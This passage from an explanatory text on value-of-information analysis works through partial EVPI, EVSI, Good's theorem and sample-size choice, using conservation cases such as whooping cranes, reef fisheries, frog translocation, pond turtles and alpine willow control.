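With probability 0.291, a test of the black-fly hypothesis confirms that flies are the cause. The manager then stops salvaging eggs, for a score of 0.589 instead of the 0.373 from restoring meadows. With probability 0.709, the test rules the flies out. The probabilities of the other seven hypotheses are then rescaled proportionally to sum to 1, and restoring meadows is still the best strategy, with an expected score of about 0.679. The expected score with the test is therefore 0.291 × 0.589 + 0.709 × 0.679 = 0.653, and the partial EVPI is 0.653 − 0.590 = 0.063, or 54 per cent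 of the total. The same calculation for human disturbance gives 0.038, or 32 per cent. Egg salvage contributes 8 per cent and rearing by costumed humans 6 per cent.

Ranking the hypotheses by likelihood would have given a different order. The experts thought a shortage of food on the refuge was the second most likely cause, with more than twice the weight of human disturbance. But testing that hypothesis would be worth nothing, because restoring the meadows is the best choice if food is short and, given the remaining uncertainty, still the best choice if it is not.

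These results depend heavily on a few surprising predictions. One, noted earlier, is that leaving eggs in the nests beats killing the flies even if flies are the problem. Killing the flies scored 0.425 in that case. If 0.425 were the best that any strategy could achieve, the partial EVPI for black flies would fall from 0.063 to 0.015, and disturbance would become the most valuable hypothesis to test. But if the experts underestimated the benefit of killing the flies, testing for them could be worth even more than 0.063. The value for disturbance also depends on a surprising prediction, that swapping eggs would score 0.740 when people are disturbing the nests, whereas keeping people away would score only 0.256. Without the option of swapping eggs, the value of testing for disturbance would drop from 0.038 to 0.003.

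So two cells out of 56 account for most of the EVPI. Asking the experts about those two again before planning any fieldwork, such as the later experiment on black flies, would have taken little effort. The weighted shortfalls in the last column of the table are a good way to find such cells in any analysis.

### Why the parts need not add up

In the crane study, the partial values of the eight hypotheses add up to the total EVPI, which Runge and colleagues warn is rare. They add up here because restoring meadows remains the best strategy when any single hypothesis is ruled out. A test can therefore improve the choice only by confirming its hypothesis, and since only one hypothesis can be true, the gains never overlap.

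Suppose a manager could move some birds to a second wetland. The move produces 100 birds if the wetland has enough food and few predators, and none if either condition fails. Spending the money on the existing population instead produces 60 birds for certain. The two conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, so the move has a 0.64 chance of success and an expected value of 64 birds. On present knowledge, the manager should move the birds.

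A survey of the food has a 0.2 chance of finding too little, in which case the manager would settle for the 60 birds. Otherwise the move goes ahead, with an expected value of 80 birds. The average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76 birds, so the survey is worth 12. A survey of the predators is also worth 12, by the same arithmetic. But with both surveys the manager can expect 0.64 × 100 + 0.36 × 60 = 85.6 birds, a gain of 21.6 rather than 24. Both conditions fail with probability 0.04, and either survey alone would then have stopped the move. Adding the two values counts those 60 birds twice, which overstates the gain by 0.04 × 60 = 2.4.

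If each condition has a probability of only 0.5, the two surveys are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The move now has an expected value of 25 birds, so the manager prefers the certain 60. A favorable food survey would raise the move's expected value to 50, which is still too low to change the choice. The food survey is therefore worth nothing by itself, and the same is true of the predator survey. A manager who valued the surveys one at a time would turn down both, but together they have a 0.25 chance of showing that the move will succeed, which would add 40 birds, so the pair is worth 10.

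The values do add up if the analyst counts them in sequence, adding the value of the first survey alone to the expected value of the second once the first result is known. With probabilities of 0.8, that gives 12 + 9.6 = 21.6 birds, and with probabilities of 0.5 it gives 0 + 10 = 10 birds. Williams and Johnson derive the same relation in another form, where the partial EVPI of a question is the total EVPI minus the EVPI that would remain, on average, after the question was answered.

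*Weighing the unknowns* (Li, Keller and colleagues, 2021) studies the control of musk thistle, a Eurasian weed whose spiny leaves keep livestock from grazing. A manager facing a new invasion can release one of three insects that attack the plant, but does not know how well each insect will work or whether the thistles will grow as they do in Australia, New Zealand or the United States. Knowing both would reduce the weed's expected growth rate by 15.6 per cent. Knowing only the thistle's biology would reduce it by 8.5 per cent, and knowing only the insects' effectiveness by 10.5 per cent. These two reductions sum to 19 per cent, more than the reduction from knowing both, so each kind of knowledge partly substitutes for the other.

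For the pink-footed geese, Williams and Johnson report a gain of 2.2 per cent from resolving uncertainty about survival and 0.1 per cent from resolving uncertainty about reproduction. Together, these gains are smaller than the 3 per cent mentioned earlier for resolving both. They also warn that such a low figure does not mean uncertainty is unimportant or monitoring could stop. The 3 per cent is what managers could still gain on top of a harvest strategy that already relies on regular information about the population.

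### Driving the outcome without affecting the choice

Modellers usually identify the important uncertainties instead by asking which inputs most affect the output. Population ecologists use elasticity analysis, which measures the proportional change in a population's growth rate after a small proportional change in survival, growth or fecundity. Engineers often use the Sobol' index, the share of the variance in an outcome that would disappear, on average, if the true value of one input were known. Neither measure refers to a decision, and Li and colleagues note that the most influential rate may be one that managers can hardly change. For example, adult survival often strongly affects the spread of woody weeds, but full-grown plants can be very hard to kill.

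Suppose that, in the wetland example, there is a 0.5 chance of a disease that would kill 30 birds whichever action the manager takes. If the manager restores the water, the disease accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the number of birds, so its Sobol' index would be sizeable. But the disease reduces the number of birds equally under both actions, so learning whether it will occur cannot change the manager's choice, and its partial EVPI is zero.

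Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend partial EVPI, which they call information value, as a measure of sensitivity for any model that supports a decision. A Sobol' index can rank the inputs, but partial EVPI has units, so it can also show whether studying the top input is worth the price. They also show that the Sobol' index equals the partial EVPI divided by the total EVPI when the decision is to choose a number, such as the capacity of a system, and the loss grows with the square of the gap between that number and the outcome. Few decisions in resource management meet these conditions, because the manager usually chooses from a short list of quite different actions.

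One of their worked examples, a choice among three flood defences, shows that information about a rejected option can be worth more than information about the preferred one, where people would be more likely to look. The defences cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. When expected flood damage is included, the €15 million defence has the lowest total cost, at €15.8 million. Learning its exact strength would be worth €81,000, but learning the strength of the €13 million defence would be worth €459,000, because the planner could switch to it and save money if it turned out to be strong.

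The example also shows that the EVPI depends on what the analyst counts as "perfect" information. If this includes the highest flood that will ever reach the defence, the EVPI is €2.3 million, but no research can reveal that flood in advance because it depends on natural variation. If the analyst counts only what the planner could in principle find out, the EVPI falls to €0.92 million. This problem does not arise in the wetland table because its scores are already averages over good and bad years.

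Straub and colleagues also apply the method to a possible flood detention basin on the Danube in Bavaria, using an interim version of a real flood model. The basin would cost €41.8 million to build and maintain and would prevent an expected €48.5 million of damage over a century, with future damage discounted at 2 per cent a year. The net benefit, calculated from unrounded figures, is €6.8 million, so the planner should build it. They calculate the value of learning about several uncertain inputs.

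| Uncertain input | Information value | Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage, as a share of direct damage | €215,000 | 0.34 |
| Height of the dike crests | €200 | 0.05 |
| Rate of outflow through a breached dike | €0 | 0.01 |

The two measures rank the inputs in the same order, but only the information value shows that a study of the dike heights would be a waste of money. It also shows that a study of indirect damage could be worth at most €215,000.

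At a discount rate of 1 per cent, later benefits count for more and the net benefit rises to €27.7 million. The planner would then build the basin at any plausible level of indirect damage, so all the information values fall practically to zero. The Sobol' indices stay the same because the model's inputs are as uncertain and as influential as before. The information values are highest at a discount rate of about 2.5 per cent, where the basin only just breaks even. On the wetland, the EVPI likewise peaked at the point of indifference between the two actions.

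### How preferences change what is worth knowing

A discount rate partly reflects how much people care about the future, so it affects the Danube values much as the swing weights affect those for the wetland. The choice of objective can matter even more. In a simpler version of the thistle analysis, Li and colleagues assume that each insect's effectiveness is known. The table gives the weed's yearly growth rate after the release of two of the insects. A rate above 1 means the weed is spreading.

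| Population that the new invasion resembles | Root-crown weevil | Receptacle gallfly |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| New Zealand | 2.47 | 1.31 |
| United States | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Average | 1.23 | 0.99 |

The third insect is not the best choice in any country. With equal weights on the three populations, the gallfly has the lowest average. A manager who knew which population applied would use the weevil in two cases and the gallfly in the third. The average would then be 0.84, so the EVPI is 0.15, or about 15 per cent.

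But a manager might care only about whether the weed declines at all. Under the same biological predictions, the weevil achieves that in two of the three cases, the gallfly in one, and no single insect achieves it in New Zealand. By that objective the weevil does at least as well as any other insect in every case, so the EVPI is zero.

This matters in practice because people who share a resource often want different things from it. Haag, Miñarro and Chennu (2022), in *Which predictive uncertainty to resolve?*, examined the issue for a small coral reef typical of Indonesia's Spermonde archipelago, where overfishing and fishing with bombs and cyanide damage the reefs. They compared leaving fishing unrestricted, banning the destructive methods, creating a protected area open only to subsistence fishing, and closing the reef to all fishing. They ran a simulation model of the corals, fish and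 fishers with 1,100 different sets of ecological assumptions to predict the results three to six years later.

The team then scored the results from four points of view: local livelihoods, conservation, maximum catch, and a balance of the three. The livelihoods and balanced views favoured a ban on destructive fishing. The conservation view favoured the protected area with subsistence fishing, and the maximum-catch view favoured no restrictions.

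For each point of view, Haag and colleagues calculated 28 partial EVPIs, one for each of seven measured outcomes under each of the four options. To find the value of knowing the future coral cover under one option, for example, they sorted 120,000 simulated results by coral cover and divided them into 300 groups of 400. Coral cover is nearly constant within a group, so the group represents what the manager would believe after learning it. They found the best option for each group, averaged the scores of these best options, and subtracted the average score of the option that was best overall. The group size must be chosen carefully, because groups of one result would give the full EVPI, as if everything were known, and a single group containing all the results would always give zero.

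Reef managers routinely monitor coral cover, and the model's predictions of it were very uncertain under every option. Even so, coral cover was not among the three most valuable things to know from any of the four points of view. A wide range of predicted cover matters little if cover rises and falls together under all the options. A manager may then be fairly sure which option will leave more coral in five years without knowing how much there will be.

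From a conservation perspective, knowing the future coral cover under the subsistence-only option would change the choice if it were below about 23 per cent or above about 62 per cent. These thresholds are useful, but partial EVPI also accounts for how likely coral cover is to cross them and how much better the alternative would then be.

Which information was valuable depended on the point of view. Better predictions of the amount of fish in the reef were valuable for the conservation view but had little value for the livelihoods view. Knowing the amount of fish sold had little value for the conservation view. Under all four views, knowing whether local people would have enough fish to eat had a high value, and knowing how many days of patrols each option would require had a low value. Information was generally less valuable for the livelihoods and maximum-catch views, because their preferred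 options outperformed the alternatives by a wider margin.

Haag and colleagues invented the four points of view to cover a range of opinion and did not interview fishers, so the rankings are not a research plan for any actual island. They also left out processes that could matter a great deal, such as changes in the size and age of the fish. The conclusion that the value of information depends on preferences is safer, because the scores U(a, s) in the formula already contain a judgment about what counts as a good result. Preferences can be uncertain too, and Haag and colleagues knew of no value-of-information study that had allowed for this. They suggest including that uncertainty in the calculation, which could show that asking people what they want from the reef would help more than surveying the reef again.

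## Valuing a particular study before it is run

Partial EVPI assumes that a study will answer its question with certainty, but a nest camera can miss a fox, and birds can have a bad year on a wetland with plenty of water. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study that may give the wrong answer. Statisticians call the calculation preposterior analysis because the analyst works out what the manager would believe after each possible result (the posterior weights) before anyone collects the data.

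Suppose the wetland manager can pay for a one-season survey whose result is either "water" or "predators". The result is correct 80 per cent of the time, whichever is the real cause.

The analyst first lists the survey's possible results, here just two, and finds the probability of each. The survey indicates water if water is the cause and the survey is right, with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or if predators are the cause and the survey is wrong, with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The probability that it indicates water is therefore 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for predators.

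Next, the analyst updates the weights for each result, using Bayes' theorem:

new weight of h after result x = p(h) × p(x | h) / p(x),

where p(x | h) is the probability of the result if hypothesis h is true, and p(x) is its overall probability. A verdict of water raises the weight on water from 0.6 to 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.857. A verdict of predators lowers it to 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.273. With these new weights, the analyst recalculates the expected value of each action and picks the best.

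| | Verdict of water | Verdict of predators |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New weight on water | 0.857 | 0.273 |
| Expected value of restoring water | 91.4 birds | 56.4 birds |
| Expected value of controlling predators | 64.3 birds | 81.8 birds |
| Best action | Restore water | Control predators |

Finally, the analyst averages the best values for the two survey results and subtracts the value of acting now. The average is 0.56 × 91.4 + 0.44 × 81.8 = 87.2 birds, so the EVSI is 87.2 − 76 = 11.2 birds. A perfect survey would be worth 20 birds, so a one-in-five error rate reduces the survey's value by 44 per cent.

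In symbols,

EVSI = E_x[max_a E_s|x[U(a, s)]] − max_a E_s[U(a, s)],

where x is the result of the study and E_s|x is the average over the hypotheses with the weights updated for that result. The second term is the same as in the EVPI.

The study's expected gain of 11.2 birds comes entirely from the chance that it points to predators. If it points to water, the manager restores the water, as already planned. A result pointing to predators, which has a probability of 0.44, changes the plan and raises the expected outcome by about 25.5 birds, and 0.44 × 25.5 is 11.2.

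Many real tests give false positives and false negatives at different rates. Canessa and colleagues calculate the EVSI of a laboratory test for the chytrid fungus at a site where managers might move their threatened frogs. The test detects the fungus 73 per cent of the time when it is present and gives a negative result 94 per cent of the time when it is absent. After a positive result, managers would leave the frogs where they are. A negative result lowers the probability of fungus from 0.5 to 0.22, and moving the frogs then has an expected value of about 117 frogs, compared with 100 for leaving them. The test is worth 10.4 frogs, or 59 per cent of the 17.5 that perfect information would be worth.

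### Why a little information can be worth nothing

If q is the probability that the wetland survey identifies the true cause, its EVSI is 44 × q − 24 birds, as long as that figure is positive. The EVSI is 11.2 birds at 80 per cent accuracy and 2.4 birds at 60 per cent. It is zero from about 54.5 per cent down to 50 per cent, where the survey is no better than a coin toss.

A survey that is 54 per cent accurate still provides some information. If it pointed to predators, the weight on water would fall from 0.6 to 0.561. But restoring the water is the better choice whenever that weight is above 0.556, so the manager would restore it whatever the survey found.

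The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to the value of a decision. If more information eventually helps, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range, whereas each extra unit of most goods adds less value than the last. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) explain that, as a consequence, nobody will buy information in small quantities, and a slight fall in its price can take a buyer from none to a lot. On the wetland, one survey with 54 per cent accuracy is worthless, but two independent ones are worth 0.75 of a bird together, because the manager would change the plan if both pointed to predators. A manager with money for only a token survey may do better to skip it.

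The result has exceptions. If the weight on water were exactly 0.556, the two actions would be equally good, and any survey better than a coin toss would have some value. The result also depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far a study is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, and assumes that the decision-maker can choose the most useful study of any given size. Even the smallest amount of information then has a positive value. For example, a camera that has a 5 per cent chance of recording conclusive evidence of the cause, and otherwise records nothing useful, is worth 5 per cent of the EVPI, or one bird. When money is short, it can be better to buy a small chance of conclusive evidence than weak evidence that is certain to arrive.

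Strong prior beliefs can also make a good study worthless. The survey with 80 per cent accuracy has no value if the manager's weight on water is above 0.83 or below 0.24.

### Good's theorem

A study's EVSI can be zero, but the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it cannot be negative for a decision-maker who maximises expected value. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability that correctly reflects a lot of evidence rather than one that correctly reflects a little. Good answered that decisions made with more evidence have an expected value at least as high.

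The proof is short, and the wetland survey illustrates it. The table splits each action's expected value into one part per verdict. Each part is the probability of the verdict times the action's expected value after that verdict.

| Action | Part from a verdict of water | Part from a verdict of predators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore water | 51.2 | 24.8 | 76 |
| Control predators | 36.0 | 36.0 | 72 |
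| Best action for each verdict | 51.2 | 36.0 | 87.2 |

A manager who acts now has to pick one action and gets the total of its row. A manager who waits for the verdict can take the larger number from each column. The larger number in a column is at least as big as the number in any particular row, so the total for waiting cannot be lower than the total for acting now. If f(a, x) is the part of action a's expected value that comes from result x, then

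Σ_x max_a f(a, x) ≥ max_a Σ_x f(a, x)

for any number of actions and results. The two sides are equal only if one action is at least as good as every other after every possible result.

Skyrms states the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The information must be free. Collecting it must not change the situation, as a nest survey does if the surveyors frighten birds off their eggs. Finally, the decision-maker must be certain that they will update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best action. A manager who expects the agency to go ahead with its original plan whatever the survey finds should not count on any gain. The proof's result can also fail to hold for people who use a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

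Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem guarantees a better result only in expectation, judged by the decision-maker's prior beliefs. Without the survey, the manager would restore the water. If water is the problem, the survey lowers the average from 100 birds to 92, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the manager will switch to predator control and get only 60. If predators are the problem, the survey raises the average from 40 birds to 80. The survey is worth having because, at the manager's weights, the possible gain if predators are the problem outweighs the possible loss if water is.

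Others had reached similar results before Good. Torsell describes a 1931 argument by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson about a person making a series of bets with more or less evidence. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

### Subtracting the costs and choosing a sample size

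The theorem applies to free information, so for a real study the manager has to subtract its price and the harm done by waiting for it. Suppose a season's delay leaves 5 per cent fewer birds under either action. The expected value with the survey falls from 87.2 to 82.8 birds, so its advantage over acting now shrinks from 11.2 birds to 6.8. At $1,000 a bird, the survey is worth at most $6,800. If the delay would reduce the number of birds by more than about 13 per cent, the manager should reject the survey even if it is free. The calculation is different if the manager can act now, keep monitoring and change the action later.

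The survey's price is harder to subtract if the money would otherwise have been spent on the birds. If paying for the survey means restoring a smaller area, the analyst should lower the bird numbers for restoration and recalculate. Canessa and colleagues note that there is no universal rule for when the value of information is high enough. Their test raises the expected number of frogs by about 10 per cent, and the managers have to judge whether that justifies setting up a programme.

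A larger study is usually more accurate but costs more. Suppose each nest the surveyors watch points to the true cause 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other nests. The survey costs $3,000 to set up plus $200 a nest, and delay costs nothing. At these odds, the manager should switch to controlling predators if more nests point to predators than to water.

| Nests watched | EVSI | EVSI at $1,000 a bird | Cost | Net gain |
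|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 birds | $2,400 | $3,200 | −$800 |
| 5 | 6.0 birds | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 | 8.7 birds | $8,700 | $5,000 | $3,700 |
| 25 | 13.2 birds | $13,200 | $8,000 | $5,200 |
| 40 | 15.6 birds | $15,600 | $11,000 | $4,600 |

Health economists call the last column the expected net benefit of sampling, and the best sample size is the one that makes it largest. Here that is about 25 nests, though any number from 20 to 30 gives a net gain within $200 of the best. Watching 100 nests would cost $23,000, which is more than a perfect answer is worth. A conventional sample-size calculation gives the number of nests needed to detect an effect of a given size with a given reliability. It doesn't include the cost of the fieldwork or how many birds depend on the answer.

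The table overstates how much the manager would learn because it counts every nest as independent evidence. Twenty-five nests on one wetland share the same weather and perhaps the same fox, so the manager may learn little more from them than from ten independent nests.

Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, simulate medical trials in which the chance that a patient's outcome is missing depends on the patient's characteristics or on the outcome itself. The missing data lower the EVSI, and making up the loss takes more extra patients than the standard corrections allow for. Wildlife studies have a similar problem when radio tags fail or animals leave the area, especially if the animals that disappear are the ones doing poorly.

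*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026), by the same team, covers studies in which treatment is not assigned at random. The method takes data from a simulated randomised trial, removes some patients so that the treated and untreated groups differ, for example in age, and then applies a standard statistical adjustment for the difference. Even then, the data are worth less than randomised data, and the loss grows with the imbalance. A larger sample can make up some of the loss, but only if the study has recorded whatever made the groups different. Ecologists often face this problem because managers tend to trap predators where predators are worst.

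### When the possibilities are too many to list

The calculation can be done by hand when there are two hypotheses and the study has two possible results. But a manager may be unsure about continuous quantities, such as adult survival, and a survey to estimate them may have millions of possible results. The analyst then has to use simulation.

The traditional method is nested simulation. The computer draws a set of values from the prior distribution and simulates the data that a study would collect if those values were true. It then draws many new sets of values from the posterior distribution for those data, runs the management model on each set, and finds the action with the highest average score. The computer repeats this for thousands of simulated studies and averages the highest scores.

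Valuing a study by nested Monte Carlo simulation takes a lot of computing because each simulated study needs its own inner set of model runs. The tutorial *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) reports that a calculation with 100,000 simulated studies and 100,000 inner runs for each took about 60 days of computing.

Cutting the number of inner runs saves time but biases the answer upward. Suppose two actions would each yield 70 birds, and with few runs each estimate is equally likely to be five birds too high or five too low. The higher of the two estimates is 75 three times out of four and 65 otherwise, for an average of 72.5. The extra 2.5 birds come from picking the higher estimate, errors included, and would make a useless study look valuable.

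Health economists have developed faster methods, because their models of diseases and treatments often have dozens of uncertain inputs. The regression method needs only one simulated study for each set of true values:

1. Draw several thousand sets of values from the prior distribution, and calculate every action's score for each set.
2. For each set, simulate one study and reduce its data to a summary, such as the proportion of tagged birds that survived.
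3. For each action, fit a smooth curve that predicts the score from the summary.
4. For each simulated study, read off the predicted score of every action and take the highest. Average these highest scores, and subtract the average predicted score of the action that is best overall.

The method works because a regression curve estimates the average score among cases with a similar summary, and that average is the score the manager would expect after seeing that result. Haag and colleagues used the same idea when they sorted their simulated reefs into groups with similar coral cover. The EVSI will be wrong unless the summary retains the useful information in the data and the curve fits well.

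Another fast method, moment matching, keeps the nested structure but needs far fewer simulated studies. The analyst uses them to estimate how much the expected scores would vary between study results, then rescales a distribution of roughly the right shape to match that variation. In the tutorial's tests, moment matching took between 9 seconds and about two minutes. It slightly overestimated the EVSI, and the tutorial recommends more than 30 simulated studies. Moment matching reduces computation even more when the analyst compares sample sizes. In *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018), nested simulation needed a billion model runs for each sample size, while moment matching needed 500,000 for all of them together.

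No method is best for every problem. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) compares four methods and describes the skills each requires. It warns that flexible regression becomes difficult when a study measures more than five or six outcomes, a problem moment matching does not have. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) gives broader good-practice recommendations for planning and reviewing an analysis, from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. The recommendations address health care decisions, so an ecologist has to adapt the examples.

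The R package voi calculates EVPI, partial EVPI and EVSI from simulated results, so analysts who use R do not have to program these methods themselves. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 version of the package from the Collaborative Network for Value of Information. The spreadsheets that Canessa and colleagues published are enough for a problem with only a few hypotheses and results.

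### The chance that a study changes nothing

An EVSI of 11.2 birds is an average of two very different cases. There is a 0.56 chance that the wetland survey will only confirm the existing plan and a 0.44 chance that it will add about 25 birds. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, object that reporting only the average hides this from managers who are reluctant to spend time and money on a study that may turn out to be useless. They propose four additional measures:

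- the change in the expected outcome after a particular result, which can be negative if the result is bad news;
- the value of a particular result, which is how much better the best action is, after that result, than the original plan;
- the standard deviation of that value across all the possible results;
- the probability that the value will be no higher than some threshold, such as zero.

For the frogs, the test has a 39.5 per cent chance of a positive result, which would change nothing, and a 60.5 per cent chance of a negative result, which would be worth 17.2 frogs. Akinlotan and colleagues summarise the test's value as 10.4 ± 8.4 frogs. Giving the two possible values and their probabilities is more informative, because the plus-or-minus form suggests that a value near 10 is likely, when the value can only be 0 or 17.2.

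The probability that a study will leave the plan unchanged is a poor basis for choosing between studies. On the wetland, it is 52 per cent for a survey with 60 per cent accuracy, 56 per cent for one with 80 per cent accuracy, and 60 per cent for a perfect one. A manager who wanted to minimise this probability would choose the least accurate survey, although its EVSI is 2.4 birds, compared with 20 for the perfect survey. That survey changes the plan most often because it raises the most false alarms.

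Aversion to a wasted study is also different from aversion to losing birds, and the two can favour opposite decisions. If the wetland manager acts now, there is a 40 per cent chance of ending up with only 40 birds. The survey with 80 per cent accuracy reduces that chance to 8 per cent, so a manager who fears a bad outcome has more reason to pay for it. In the frog example, the same fear gives less reason to test, because leaving the frogs alone keeps about 100 for certain, while testing and then acting on the result brings a 13.5 per cent chance of a false negative that leaves only 55. An EVSI calculated in utilities accounts for this aversion to bad outcomes.

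The additional measures are more revealing in a second example, a plan to reintroduce the European pond terrapin, a freshwater turtle, to Liguria in northern Italy. Managers can release captive-bred turtles at age three, four or five, and want as many as possible to survive to six. Turtles are safer in captivity than in the wild, which favours a late release. But the shock of release may kill some of them in their first year outside, and nobody knows which ages it affects most. Canessa and colleagues gave a weight of 0.4 to the hypothesis that release causes no such deaths, 0.2 to the hypothesis that the effect is worse for younger turtles, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it is worse for older ones.

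Given current knowledge, releasing the turtles at age four is best, with an expected survival of 62.0 per cent. This is a compromise, because age five would be best under the first two hypotheses and age three under the last. Knowing which hypothesis is true would raise expected survival by 3.9 percentage points.

Akinlotan and colleagues compare three possible trials, each of which would release ten turtles of a single age and follow them for a year.

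| Age of the turtles in the trial | EVSI (percentage points) | Standard deviation | Chance of no change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.4 | 1.8 | 66.4% |
| Four | 2.1 | 2.6 | 18.4% |
| Five | 3.4 | 2.4 | 6.3% |

The trial with five-year-olds is the best by every measure except the standard deviation, and it provides nearly nine-tenths of the value of perfect information. The hypotheses differ most in their predictions for this age group, with survival over the year at 90, 86 or 40 per cent. For three-year-olds, the predictions are 85, 72 and 68 per cent, which are hard to distinguish with ten animals. So the managers would learn most from releasing turtles at the age with the lowest expected survival given present knowledge.

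If six or fewer of the ten survive, the managers should release the rest at three, and if eight or more survive, at five. They would keep the plan to release at four only if exactly seven survive. When few survive, expected survival under the best plan falls by about 7 points, but the result is still worth about 6 points because expected survival would be that much lower if the managers released the turtles at four.

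The trial has a 94 per cent chance of changing the plan, but most of the changes would bring only a small improvement. Akinlotan and colleagues calculate a 66 per cent chance that the gain will be less than 5 percentage points. The most likely result, nine survivors, would bring a gain of about 2 points. Whether that justifies the trial depends on what the managers would lose by waiting a year for the result.

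## Finding a strategy that holds up without further learning

When the EVPI is low, no study of the listed hypotheses can be worth much, however accurate it is. The EVPI also equals the expected regret of the action the manager already prefers, so a low value means that this action does nearly as well, on average, as a fully informed manager would. Li and colleagues conclude that further learning is unnecessary if resolving the uncertainty would not improve the outcome.

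We can measure how close a strategy comes to the best possible result by dividing the expected score of acting now by the expected score with perfect information. Restoring the water on the wetland achieves 76 / 96, or 79 per cent, and the nesting islands achieve 91 / 96, or 95 per cent. For the whooping cranes, restoring meadows achieves 0.590 / 0.707, or 83 per cent. On this measure the islands are a robust strategy, while the other two have considerable room for improvement.

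### Willows in the Australian Alps

The grey sallow willow (*Salix cinerea*) is a Eurasian shrub that has invaded the Bogong High Plains, about 18,000 hectares of alpine and subalpine country in Victoria, Australia. In 2003 a severe wildfire burned most of the plains and exposed wet ground that bog and heath plants had covered, and willow seedlings then came up in large numbers. The shrub is abundant in the surrounding valleys, its seeds can travel tens of kilometres, and it can regrow after a fire. *Optimizing invasive species control across space* (Giljohann, Hauser and colleagues, 2011) reports that the plains have more than 1,800 hectares of bogs and other suitable habitat, and that the yearly budget pays for searching only a small part of it.

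The managers did not know how often fires would return, how quickly willows grow and reproduce there, or how well their own treatments worked. Moore and Runge (2012), in *Combining Structured Decision Making and Value-of-Information Analyses to Identify Robust Management Strategies*, carried out a formal decision analysis with them. The managers wanted to limit the damage from willows, especially in the bogs, which are a threatened community. They had to decide whether to spend the money treating willows only inside the bogs or also treating the willows elsewhere that supply the seed.

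Moore and Runge built a dynamic model of how the willows change over time as fires occur, seeds spread and crews remove plants. They looked for the best strategy at each of a range of budgets, then used value-of-information analysis to see how much the best strategy depended on what the managers did not know. According to *Saving Australia's wetlands from tenacious willows*, a statement from Moore's research group, the model projected the amount of willow in the landscape over 200 years under 10,000 scenarios. Treating willows only in the bogs was the best strategy in nearly all of them, unless the budget rose substantially.

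This pattern makes the EVPI low, because a strategy has no regret in any scenario where it is the best available. Suppose, for illustration, that treating only the bogs was the wrong choice in 100 of the 10,000 scenarios, and that in each of those it scored below the best strategy by 10 per cent of the average score. The EVPI would then be 0.1 per cent of that average. Moore and Runge concluded that adaptive management would have little value for this problem, since the managers would almost always keep doing what they were already doing.

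Moore attributes the result to the region having many more seed sources than bogs, and to managers being unable to afford to remove enough sources to make a difference. As an invented example, suppose a crew can treat 40 sites a year in a district with 50 bogs and 1,000 stands of seeding willows, all the same size. Moving half the crew's effort to the stands cuts the seed supply by 2 per cent and leaves 20 more bogs untreated. With enough money for 800 sites, the crew could treat every bog and still remove three-quarters of the stands.

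Fire is the main driver of the invasion, but seed dispersal distance may have mattered more to the choice of strategy because it could change where the crew should work. In the same example, if seeds travel a long way, all 1,000 stands threaten the bogs and treating 20 of them achieves almost nothing. If seeds travel only a short way, perhaps only 30 stands are close enough to matter, and treating 20 would cut the seed supply by two-thirds. More frequent fires would produce more seedlings wherever the crew worked, which would worsen the outcome without favouring either strategy as clearly. In this respect, fire resembles the disease that killed 30 wetland birds under either action.

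There is some field evidence that clearing willows from the bogs works. A writer for VNPA's *Park Watch* (2013), the magazine of a Victorian conservation group, spent a weekend removing willows from the Falls Creek bogs with some 26 other members. The writer reports that many areas once thick with willows had only scattered regrowth or seedlings. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, and it covers only a few years of a 200-year plan.

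Giljohann and colleagues studied the same invasion over a single five-month season, and their work includes a simple robustness check that needs no EVPI. They wanted to know whether crews should clear a few places thoroughly or cover more ground less thoroughly. From marked plants in five one-hectare plots, they estimated the share of willows that a crew of three finds and treats as

share treated = 1 − exp(−k × minutes spent per hectare),

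with k = 0.0057, give or take 0.0007. By this formula, the first hour on a hectare treats 29 per cent of its willows, while the third hour adds only 15 percentage points. If two hectares are equally infested, the crew should therefore move on before it has finished the first. At the low end of the range for k, the figures are 26 per cent and 14 points, and at the high end 32 per cent and 15 points. The advice is the same throughout, and Giljohann and colleagues found that the best allocation across the whole landscape also changed little over this range. Their calculation left out travel time, which would favour longer visits. Crews may also find the advice hard to follow, because some told the team that their morale drops when they feel they are not treating everything.

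Neither result would necessarily hold for managers with different goals. When Giljohann and colleagues valued a willow-free hectare equally everywhere, the best plan for a budget of about $250,000 covered 2,702 hectares. When they gave bog and wet heath double the value, the best plan for the same budget covered 2,166 hectares and treated the bogs more thoroughly. For *Spatial prioritization for widespread invasive species control* (2024), Carter, Mills and colleagues asked about 20 staff from eight public agencies what they wanted from willow control across a much larger area, 102,145 square kilometres of eastern Victoria. The staff wanted to protect threatened plants, animals and vegetation now and to limit future spread.

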